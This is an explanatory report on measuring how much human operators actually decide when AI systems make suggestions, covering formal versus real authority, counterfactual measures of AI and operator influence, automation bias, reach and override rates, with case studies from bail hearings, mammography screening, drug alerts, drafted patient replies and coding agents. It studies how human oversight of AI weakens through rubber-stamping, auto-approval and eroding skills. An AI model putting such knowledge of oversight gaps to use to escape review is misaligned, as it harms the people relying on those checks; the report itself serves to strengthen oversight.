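# Measuring how much human operators actually decide in AI-assisted work

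## What it means for an operator to decide

Many AI systems leave the final decision to a person. A program marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. A judge setting bail receives a score estimating how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user, proposes a command and waits for approval. The operator is the person who receives such an output and has to decide what happens next. The output is a suggestion, whether it is an alert, a score, a draft or a request to run a command.

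Governments rely heavily on this arrangement, usually under the name of "human oversight" or "a human in the loop". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, but Green found that the evidence suggests otherwise. It is easy to establish that an operator exists, because a form usually names one, but finding out whether that person decides anything takes more work. The first step is to apply a distinction that economists drew long before current AI systems existed.

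### Formal and effective authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have rights over a board of directors they barely control, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

Their model has a boss and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. The subordinate investigates and learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, and the boss learns it independently with probability *E*. If the boss knows the payoffs, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate proposed. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out worse. The proposal therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the boss informs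 herself about one project choice in ten and the subordinate about nine in ten, the subordinate's preference prevails 81% of the time, even though the boss could overrule it every time. The boss's preference prevails 10% of the time, and in the remaining 9% neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

Rubber-stamping can be sensible in this model. The boss expects a profit of *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, less the cost of her own investigation. *B* is the profit from her favourite project, and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. When *α* is close to 1, she loses little by approving the subordinate's choice. Overload and urgent deadlines lower *E* and so reduce her control.

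An AI system can take the subordinate's place. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a study of AI advice to managers, Park (2026) argued that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Park also noted that a boss can retrain a subordinate or change the incentives, whereas a company that buys a commercial model cannot undo the value judgements that the vendor trained into it.

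An operator's counterpart to real authority is effective decision authority, the extent to which the outcome depends on the operator's own judgement. This takes more than information, because real operators, unlike the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, sometimes do not overrule even when they know better. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives one reason in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): operators may fear the consequences of an override if the system later turns out to have been right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) argue that approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it up the hierarchy.

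### Two counterfactual questions

A hypothetical clerk in a benefits office receives sixty applications a day, each with an AI system's recommendation to grant or refuse it. No decision takes effect until she signs it, and she may reject any recommendation. Over a year, she approves every recommendation.

Two very different clerks could produce that record, with the same signatures. One opens each file, works out the entitlement herself and finds the recommendation right every time. The other reads the recommendation and signs, although on her own she would have refused benefits to some of the people she approved.

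To tell the clerks apart, an investigator has to ask two questions about what would have happened otherwise. The first is whether the operator's decision would differ without the AI. The answer gives the AI influence, which is the change in the operator's decisions caused by showing the suggestion. The second is whether the outcome would differ without the operator. The answer gives the operator influence, which is the change in outcomes caused by having an operator instead of carrying out every suggestion automatically. "Outcome" here means the decision that takes effect, whether or not the operator's changes improve it. People often treat an answer to one question as an answer to both, but every combination of answers can occur.

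| | Outcome would differ without the operator | Outcome would be the same without the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision would differ without the AI** | A judge lets a risk score sway some decisions and rejects its recommendation in others | A clerk signs every recommendation, including some she would have decided differently on her own |
| **Decision would be the same without the AI** | A doctor pays no attention to the alerts and sometimes does what they advise against | A clerk works out every file for herself and always arrives at the recommendation |

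*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides notation that makes the table exact: *A* is the AI's recommendation in a case, *D*(0) is the decision a person would make without seeing it, and *D*(1) is the decision the same person would make after seeing it. The AI has influence in the case if *D*(1) differs from *D*(0), and the operator has influence if *D*(1) differs from *A*. With only two options, such as grant and refuse, both can have influence in a single case only if seeing the suggestion makes the operator choose the opposite. With more options this happens easily, as when an operator who would have awarded 100 euros sees a suggestion of 200 and awards 150. An operator who follows some suggestions and rejects others over many cases also belongs in the top left cell.

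Nobody can observe both *D*(0) and *D*(1) for the same person and the same case at the same moment, so researchers compare groups of cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a recommendation, calculated by formula from the defendant's age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen subset of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of the 943 cases where the judge didn't receive it and about 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge did. The increase of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is evidence of AI influence. The judge still departed from the recommendation in roughly a quarter of the cases that came with one, so the operator had influence too, and a good deal more than the AI. The 70% is the baseline agreement, the rate at which the operator would have chosen what the AI suggests without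 seeing it, so looking only at the 75.5% would badly overstate the recommendation's effect.

The wrong comparison can also exaggerate the operator's part. If the clerk stays at home, no letters go out, and in that sense every decision depends on her. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a required approval of this kind a gate, as opposed to a switch, where the system acts by default and a person can step in to stop or change the result. A gate is causally necessary for every output, yet a person who clicks "approve" each time without judging exercises no oversight. The right comparison for operator influence is with an office where recommendations take effect without a signature. Compared with that office, a clerk who signs everything makes no difference.

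This holds even for the careful clerk, even though she would have stopped a bad recommendation and the outcome depended on her judgement in that sense. Baum and Laux describe a monitor in a similar position, who watches and deliberately leaves the system alone. The output is the same as it would have been without the monitor, but a defective one would not have got through. If the system never errs on ordinary files, this readiness can be observed only by giving the operator a wrong suggestion and seeing what she does with it.

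### Automation bias

The careless clerk may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. The idea comes from research on aviation and other heavily automated work. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, uses a definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the system raised no alert. A doctor who relies on prescribing software can commit the first by avoiding a suitable drug after a mistaken warning, and the second by overlooking a dangerous combination that the software failed to flag.

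Lack of checking explains only some of these errors. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, human factors studies found that some people follow wrong advice even after looking at the information that contradicts it. Forcing an operator to open the file therefore does not guarantee that they will reject wrong advice.

The definition also excludes an operator who follows a wrong suggestion with no means of knowing better, because that operator lacks information. Nor does frequent agreement with a tool establish automation bias. The EDPS cited as a classic case the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This may have been automation bias, but officers who read the same criminal records and weighed them as the tool did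 would also have agreed with it frequently, and the example includes no figure for what officers decided without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, notes more generally that alignment with an AI does not reveal how its advice influenced the person.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found the same difficulty in law. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. But proving that the bias occurred requires evidence from more than one decision, and it requires knowing the unbiased correct decision, which for many cases nobody knows.

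A signature is therefore compatible with every cell of the table except those in which the operator changes the outcome, and even there the operator signs every suggestion left unchanged. The label "human in the loop" is vaguer. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, traced it to remotely controlled machines, where a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. Decisions about loans or benefits have no such return path, and one common definition requires only human input "at some level". *Humanwashing* advises readers who encounter the phrase to ask what effect the person has and whether any work shows that effect.

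### The indicators

Several measurements bear on the two questions, but most address only one. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions the operator lets stand, and the override rate is the share the operator rejects or changes. Both concern operator influence, since each override makes the result differ from what the system would have done alone. Review time, the interval between a suggestion's arrival and the decision on it, only puts an upper limit on operator influence. Four seconds, for example, is too short to weigh a ten-page file. Approval settings determine which of a coding agent's actions are put to the user for approval. They also concern operator influence, because under auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time, the user has no say over the individual action before it happens.

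A planted error is a suggestion that the investigator knows is wrong and inserts to see whether the operator stops it. The catch rate measures operator influence where it matters most, on wrong suggestions. It also gives some evidence about AI influence if the operators would have got the same cases right unaided. Only comparing decisions made with and without the AI measures AI influence directly. This is also the most laborious of the methods, because someone must withhold the suggestion from real operators in comparable cases.

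Regulators have begun to ask for most of these. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment for EU institutions, includes override frequency, error detection rate, operators' average reaction time, regular injections of simulated anomalies, and periodic tests of operators without the system's support. It does not match the items to the two questions, and an institution could complete most of the list without learning how far its system shapes its staff's decisions.

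Override rates can also mislead in either direction. A low rate can come from an excellent system or an inattentive operator. A high rate does not guarantee meaningful oversight either, according to *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), which recommends that auditors combine the rates with reviews of individual cases. Under the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent intervention is faulty and should not be in use. Attempts to express the operator's share as a single number, some of which use entropy (a measure of uncertainty), have the same ambiguities.

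### Why the answer matters

The most immediate concern is responsibility. Zheng and colleagues warn that an operator with only formal authority may take the blame for outcomes she could not meaningfully control, while the organisation that chose the system points to her signature. Under data protection law, a signature is already not enough in some circumstances. As the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, an organisation cannot escape the EU's rules on automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement".

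Whether operators actually decide matters for safety because organisations count them as a safeguard. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, cites military officers who approved the outputs of targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who approve one agent request after another stop paying attention, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need to notice mistakes. Much of their evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so the size of the effect for agents is still uncertain. If they are right, operators' effective decision authority can shrink over the years while their formal authority stays the same, and a single measurement at launch will miss the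 decline.

Operators can still steer an AI tool that influences their decisions, just as drivers still steer when a good map changes their route. But the common assurance that people steer AI is wrong when operators would have decided otherwise without the system and would not stop its errors. In Park's terms, an organisation without diagnostics cannot tell whether it is exercising a judgement or inheriting one.

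*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, raises a more sweeping objection. It argues that officers can verify an AI's analysis properly only by repeating the work the system was meant to save them, so an agency can have the time savings or the human judgement but not both in full. This seems too strong as a general rule. Looking up a legal citation takes less time than finding the right one, and a programmer can often run a test faster than write the code it tests. The objection is strongest where checking means redoing the whole analysis. For example, an officer has to read a long case file to find out what a summary of it left out.

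## Finding which decisions reach a person

An operator can influence only the decisions that reach her, so measurement starts with a list of every decision in the process and who makes it. The list has to include decisions that someone made before the operator saw any suggestion, because these can settle far more cases than she does.

### Listing the decisions

Suppose the clerk's benefits office grows until 600 applications arrive each day. The software now settles 540 of them by itself and sends the other 60 to the clerk with a recommendation. An investigator who only watches the clerk sees sixty decisions a day. The inventory also has to answer these questions:

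- Which cases does a person open? The software picks the 60, following a rule that a manager or the vendor wrote.
- Which options does the screen show? If the clerk can only grant or refuse, someone has already ruled out asking the applicant for a missing document.
- What is the default? The form may open with "refuse" already selected.
- What happens if nobody acts? The recommendation may take effect after two weeks, or the application may wait until someone signs it.

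Next to each entry the investigator writes who decides, which could be the software, the clerk, a manager, the vendor or even the applicant.

The inventory should also include changes to the rules. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, classifies the ways a person can intervene when an AI system decides case by case. The person can reject a decision, modify it, or change the data, thresholds or rules behind it, for the current case or for certain types of future case. In one example, a monitoring system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates too much. The plant operator can ignore the warning, or she can raise the threshold and check old cases to see whether the correct warnings would still have appeared. A count of overrides would include the ignored warning but miss the new threshold,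 which can affect many more decisions.

### Reach

Reach is the share of all decisions in a process that come before a person at all. In the benefits office it is 60 out of 600, or 10%. If the clerk overrides 12 of her 60 recommendations, her override rate is 20%, which suggests a critical reviewer. But 12 out of 600 is 2%, and the other 98% of applications end as the software would have decided them. In general:

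share of all outcomes the operator changes = reach × override rate

A clerk who saw all 600 applications and overrode 2% of the recommendations would change just as many outcomes, 12. An override rate published without the share of decisions that reach the operator is therefore almost useless for measuring the operator's part in the whole process.

The formula counts every case equally. If the software passes the hardest applications to the clerk, 2% may understate the importance of her 12 changes. However, she cannot correct any mistakes the software makes in the 540 applications it settles alone.

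American health insurance provides a real example, though not one limited to AI. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, require advance approval for many treatments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed. This means insurers reversed about 9% of all denials, and roughly nine in ten stood. People probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the 80.7% reversal rate can't be applied to all denials. KFF also notes that a reversal may mean only that the original request lacked a document.

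Sometimes nobody outside an organisation can calculate how many of its decisions reach a person. A federal regulation now requires insurers in several programmes to publish the percentage of appealed denials they overturned, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that publishing the number of appeals is optional. An insurer that reports 0% does not have to reveal whether it rejected every appeal or received none. Medicare Advantage insurers report their counts to the government separately. In Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, large insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in 2025, but the required percentages are not enough to work out how many denials anyone looked at again.

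### A screening programme in which radiologists read every exam

Breast cancer screening offers better data, and two large studies of AI differed greatly in which decisions reached radiologists. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which added AI to this routine at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The sites screened 463,094 women, and for 260,739 of them at least one radiologist used a viewer with AI support.

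The software scored every exam and tagged the least suspicious ones as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious exams, it displayed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged such an exam normal, an alert called the safety net appeared, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software left the remaining exams unmarked. Radiologists still read every exam, so reach was 100%.

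In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 exams (59.4%) as normal. Another 3,959 exams (1.5%) scored high enough for an alert, but the alert appeared only for the 2,233 that a radiologist had judged normal. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in the group. The acceptance rate depends heavily on the denominator. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, which was 27% of the alerts the software generated and 0.4% of all exams in the group.

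Radiologists sent 8,032 of the exams tagged as normal (5.2%) to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Not all of these referrals were strictly overrides. For 152,970 women, only one radiologist used the AI-supported viewer, and the other may never have seen the tag.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3, a difference that could be due to chance. The adjustment matters a lot because exams were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the AI-supported viewer, and Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that the tags affected this choice. Some radiologists read the exams tagged as normal in the AI-supported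 viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The result held up under several alternative analyses, but Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study and helped design it and write it up.

An inventory should find decisions like this one. The researchers had planned for radiologists to choose a viewer, but not for the software's output to influence that choice before anyone had read the exam.

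Eisemann and colleagues also recalculated their results as if radiologists had not read any of the exams tagged as normal. Radiologists would then have read about 43% of exams across the study. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. These figures suggest that reading the tagged exams led to many recalls and found few cancers, though it led to a diagnosis for 20 women in the AI group.

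### A screening programme in which most exams go unread

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial of such a workflow in Córdoba, Spain. Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and assessed each woman's exam in two ways. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI strategy, software scored the exam from 1 to 10 and classified it as normal, without any human reading, if the score was 7 or lower. Two radiologists read the remaining exams with AI support.

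The software cleared 19,917 exams in this way, which left 11,384 for the radiologists. Reach was 36.4%, and the number of readings fell by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without it, and recalled 5.5% of women, compared with 4.8%, a relative rise of 14.8%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 5%, so the AI strategy failed their recall test. Allegretto's trade-press report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly describes the recall result as having passed.

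| | Eisemann and colleagues (PRAIM) | Córdoba trial, from OncoDaily |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk exams** | Software tags them and radiologists read them | Software classifies them as normal and nobody reads them |
| **Reach with AI** | 100% | 36.4% |
| **Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI** | 6.7 and 5.7 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| **Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI** | 37.4 and 38.3 | 55 and 48 |
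| **Comparison** | Different women, with statistical adjustment | The same exams, assessed both ways |

Detection rose by about one cancer per 1,000 women in both studies, although radiologists in Córdoba read only about a third of the exams under the AI strategy. Low reach therefore need not worsen results, but the radiologists had no influence over 63.6% of the exams, whatever their override rate on the rest. For those exams, the choice of 7 as the cut-off replaced a radiologist's judgement. The trial's public registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, lists this cut-off and an expected workload reduction of more than 50%. An inventory would list the people who chose the cut-off as the decision-makers for about 20,000 exams.

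AI can reduce workload even when every case still reaches a person. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,915 women, AI sorted mammography exams into those to be read by one radiologist and those to be read by two. Screen-reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, but at least one radiologist still read every exam.

Low reach also makes errors harder to find. The two strategies in Córdoba together detected 252 cancers, and the AI strategy missed 24 of them. The software had classified 11 of those 24 as low risk, so no radiologist saw them under the AI strategy. The researchers know about these 11 because two radiologists read every exam under the standard strategy. A clinic that used only the AI workflow would learn of such cancers later, if at all. To estimate how many it misses, it could send a random sample of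 the cleared exams to a radiologist or, before adopting the system, run the software on old exams whose outcomes are known. A Norwegian study of old exams, which Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, estimated that triage could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

### What to log for each decision

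The inventory covers kinds of decision, and a log covers individual ones. PRAIM is a good model for a log because it separates alerts that the software generated, alerts that a radiologist saw and alerts that changed the radiologist's assessment. A log that stored only the final assessment would have lost all three numbers. Six items are enough for most of the measurements in the rest of this field:

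| Item | Example from a mammogram alert | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator's own first answer, if any** | The radiologist judges the exam normal | Reveals whether the suggestion changed the answer |
| **Suggestion** | An alert with a marked area, and whether it appeared on screen | Separates suggestions shown from suggestions only generated |
| **Final action** | The radiologist changes or keeps the assessment | Gives acceptances and overrides |
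| **Time stamps** | When the exam opened, the alert appeared and the radiologist answered | Gives the order of events and the review time |
| **Outcome** | Recall, biopsy, diagnosis, or a cancer found later | Reveals who was right |
| **Who set the default** | The developers chose the alert threshold | Identifies who decided the cases in which nobody acted |

Most systems show the suggestion immediately, so they cannot record the operator's own first answer. Without that answer, an investigator cannot tell a careful operator from a careless one using the log alone. Radiologists, too, sometimes accept wrong suggestions. PRAIM's design comes close to recording an independent answer, and Eisemann and colleagues argue that holding back the alert limits automation bias. But a radiologist who opened an exam without a "normal" tag already knew that the software had not cleared it, so the first answer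 in such a log only approximates what the operator would have decided without the AI.

Outcomes can take years to arrive. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. The log should therefore let someone fill in the outcome later. It should also record the system version, since Vara updated the software ten times during the study and replaced the underlying AI models in three of those updates. Cases that never reached a person also need an entry, with the operator's fields left blank, because nobody can calculate the reach without them.

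### Goals, plans, actions or results

Someone still has to choose what counts as one decision. This is fairly easy for mammograms, since each exam ends in a recall or no recall. It is harder when an AI agent works on a task for an hour. The user can set the goal, agree to a plan, approve single actions along the way, or judge the finished result, and how much the user appears to decide depends on which of these is counted.

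In June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, published figures on who makes the decisions in coding sessions. A classifier listed all the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Combining these into one percentage would be misleading because the result depends on how many decisions of each kind the classifier counts. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, a user with these averages would make 25 out of 100, and that share would fall if the classifier split the same execution work into smaller steps. The figures also don't show how much Claude influenced the users' decisions, since a user may have chosen an approach because Claude suggested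 it.

Measuring only finished results misses the work people do early. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) put effort into planning with their agents so that they would have less to review and repair afterwards. If such a developer then accepts the code with few changes, a measure based on results would make her look passive. Some users interviewed for *From Watching to Steering* (2026) did care mostly about the final outcome and trusted the agent with the steps in between, while others often inspected the steps to keep a sense of control.

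Plans have the opposite problem: one approval can cover many decisions. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks an agent to control who can see what on a peer-review web page. The agent's plan includes the decision to hide reviewers' names from authors, but this is easy to miss in a long document, and the easiest thing to do is accept the whole plan. Aporia, the paper's tool, instead gives the programmer yes/no questions about the design and stores each answer in a list, where the programmer can change or revoke it. This list is close to the log described above and lets an investigator count design decisions instead of approved plans.

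The best level to measure depends on where a mistake would do harm and whether anyone could still correct it. If a programmer can test a piece of code and throw it away, her decision on the result matters most. If an agent can delete a database or send an email, judging the result is too late, so the investigator has to look at single actions. For a screening programme that leaves most exams unread, the investigator should list the choice of cut-off separately, alongside the radiologists' readings. The investigator should always report each level separately and calculate reach and the override rate at the same level before multiplying them.

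## Counting acceptances and overrides

Once a log exists, the quickest measurement is to count how often the operator accepts the system's suggestions. The acceptance and override rates are the percentages of suggestions shown to her that she accepts and overrides, so they add up to 100% if every suggestion is classified as one or the other. The rates are easy to calculate, but classifying the suggestions is harder and can change the rates substantially.

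### What goes into the count

Suppose the benefits office also has software that drafts letters to applicants. In one week the clerk receives 100 drafts. She sends 40 unchanged, corrects the wording in 10, changes the amount or the reason in 20, discards 10 and writes her own letters, and never opens the remaining 20.

| Rule | Calculation | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only unchanged drafts count as accepted | 40 of 100 | 40% |
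| Drafts with corrected wording also count | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| All edited drafts count | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| All edited drafts count, and the total excludes unopened drafts | 70 of 80 | 87.5% |

The strict definition counts any change as an override, so the acceptance rate is 40%. But fixing a comma is not a judgement about someone's benefits, and an office that wants to look efficient could truthfully publish 87.5% under a looser definition. It is safer to publish the five counts and let readers combine them.

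How to count unopened draft letters depends on what happens to them by default. If an unopened letter goes out anyway, ignoring it has the same effect as accepting it. If it waits for the operator, she has neither accepted nor overridden it, and it should be counted separately.

The choice of unit matters when counting suggestions, as it does when counting decisions. If a suggested letter settles five separate payments and the clerk changes one, the override rate is 100% counted by letter and 20% counted by payment. Repeated warnings cause a similar problem. If software shows the same warning each time a doctor renews a prescription, and she dismisses it each time, one judgement is counted as many overrides.

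### Equal rates from very different operators

If the AI is wrong in 2% of its recommendations to grant or refuse benefits, 200 of every 10,000 recommendations are wrong.

| Clerk | Wrong recommendations stopped | Correct recommendations rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and catches every error | 200 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 98% |
| Reads nothing and signs | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 100% |
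| Rejects the wrong files | 0 of 200 | 200 of 9,800 | 98% |

Two percentage points separate perfect oversight from none, and nothing at all separates the perfect clerk from one who overrides only correct recommendations. In general, if *q* is the AI's error rate, *c* the operator's catch rate and *f* the share of correct suggestions she rejects:

acceptance rate = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *q*(1 − *c*)

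The investigator usually wants *c*, but the log gives only the left-hand side, and many combinations of *q*, *f* and *c* produce the same number. Small samples make *c* even harder to estimate. At sixty files a day, the perfect clerk sees 1.2 errors on average and none on about 30% of days. On those days, her record is identical to that of the clerk who reads nothing.

The rate becomes more useful if the investigator knows the error rate from another source, such as an audit of closed files. An operator can't have stopped more errors than she made overrides, so:

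catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If an audit finds that 10% of recommendations were wrong and the clerk overrode 2%, she caught at most a fifth of the errors and may have caught none. A very low override rate can therefore prove that oversight failed, but no override rate can prove that it worked, because the overridden recommendations may have been correct.

### Drug alerts: overriding as judgement and as habit

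Hospitals have studied overrides for more than twenty years. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for instance, the dose looks too high or the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug. Many of these alerts use fixed rules instead of machine learning, but the doctor is in the same position as any other operator because she can change the order or override the alert.

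Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, clinicians or pharmacists also used guidelines and patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

The override rate does not predict the share of overrides that are appropriate. In one of the reviewed studies, Nanji and colleagues found that doctors in outpatient practices overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference, which matters to patients because all five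 studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

A study from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul resembles the worked example above, with the proportions reversed. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the medical records behind 382 alerts. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant to the patient, so a doctor with perfect judgement would have overridden the other 354 (92.7%). The doctors in the study overrode almost the same number, 355 (92.9%), but these included 15 of the 28 relevant alerts.

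Doctors overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts and 54% of the relevant ones, so relevance made a difference, but they still overrode more than half of the alerts the system exists to provide. The exact counts are uncertain because the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and even less on whether the doctor had responded well. The team also drew its sample from 20 alerts that doctors frequently overrode, so 7.3% is not an estimate for all of the hospital's alerts.

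The Seoul study also shows that logs can count overrides as acceptances. The alerts did not interrupt the doctor or ask for a response. The log recorded an override if the order stayed unchanged and an acceptance if the doctor deleted it. The reviewers found that many doctors had deleted an order and then entered the same prescription again, and they counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override. At least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted were overrides. In an earlier study of the same hospital, based on logs alone, the team had reported an override rate of 61.9%. Part of the gap between 61.9% and 92.9% comes from the choice of alerts and a change of drug database, but a good part comes from how overrides were defined.

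At such rates, overriding can become a reflex. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital in 2023, about 11 per patient with at least one alert. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, often with good reason. In 90% of the alerts, the prescribed drug was not the one in the patient's allergy record but usually a related drug, and in 70% of cases the patient had already received the prescribed drug.

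The override rate barely varied with the type of alert, which suggests habit. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% of the rest. They overrode 98.9% when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. The reasons prescribers had to select may not help an investigator tell judgement from reflex, because doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Masud and colleagues call this automatism, though they can't rule out that almost all the overrides were correct.

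Doctors responded quite differently to a narrower alert, studied in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which warns about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before. When the patient had no such record, the counts work out at 912 acceptances and 37 overrides, or 96%. Doctors were apparently taking the patient's history into account, as we would expect if they were using their own judgement. Emergency doctors accepted 96% of the alerts and rheumatologists 43%, perhaps because rheumatologists' patients are more likely to have taken these painkillers before.

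An investigator can repeat this check without reviewing any files by splitting the log by something that should matter to a careful operator, such as the severity of the warning or the size of the benefit, and comparing acceptance or override rates between the groups. If the rate varies with these facts, that is evidence of judgement. A flat rate suggests habit, but less strongly, because a careful operator could also produce one if suggestions of every kind were equally bad.

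Hospitals also influence the rate through how they design alerts. In a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1.0%. These rates differ partly because the hospital used higher alert levels for more serious problems. But pharmacists can adjust the levels, and the study attributes some of the uncorrected prescriptions to problems that the hospital had downgraded to reminders. Differences in override rates between hospitals therefore partly reflect their alert settings.

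### Drafted replies to patients

Patients in many health systems can message their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals now use language models to draft the replies. The clinician sees the message and the draft, then clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply".

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live clinical use. The three that reported how often clinicians started from the AI draft gave averages of 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In one of these pilots, the figure later reached 35.8%, after nurses had joined. Clinicians in that pilot used only 2.6% of the drafts with few or no edits. A broader review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the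 drafts and edited nearly every one before sending it.

By these figures, clinicians have plenty of operator influence. If the system had sent its drafts automatically, patients would have received very different replies. The figures are less informative about AI influence, because a clinician who clicks "Start Blank Reply" may have read the draft first. In one of the reviewed trials, Tai-Seale and colleagues gave some doctors access to drafts earlier than others. Those with access wrote significantly longer replies and kept pleasantries from the drafts, even when they rewrote the substance.

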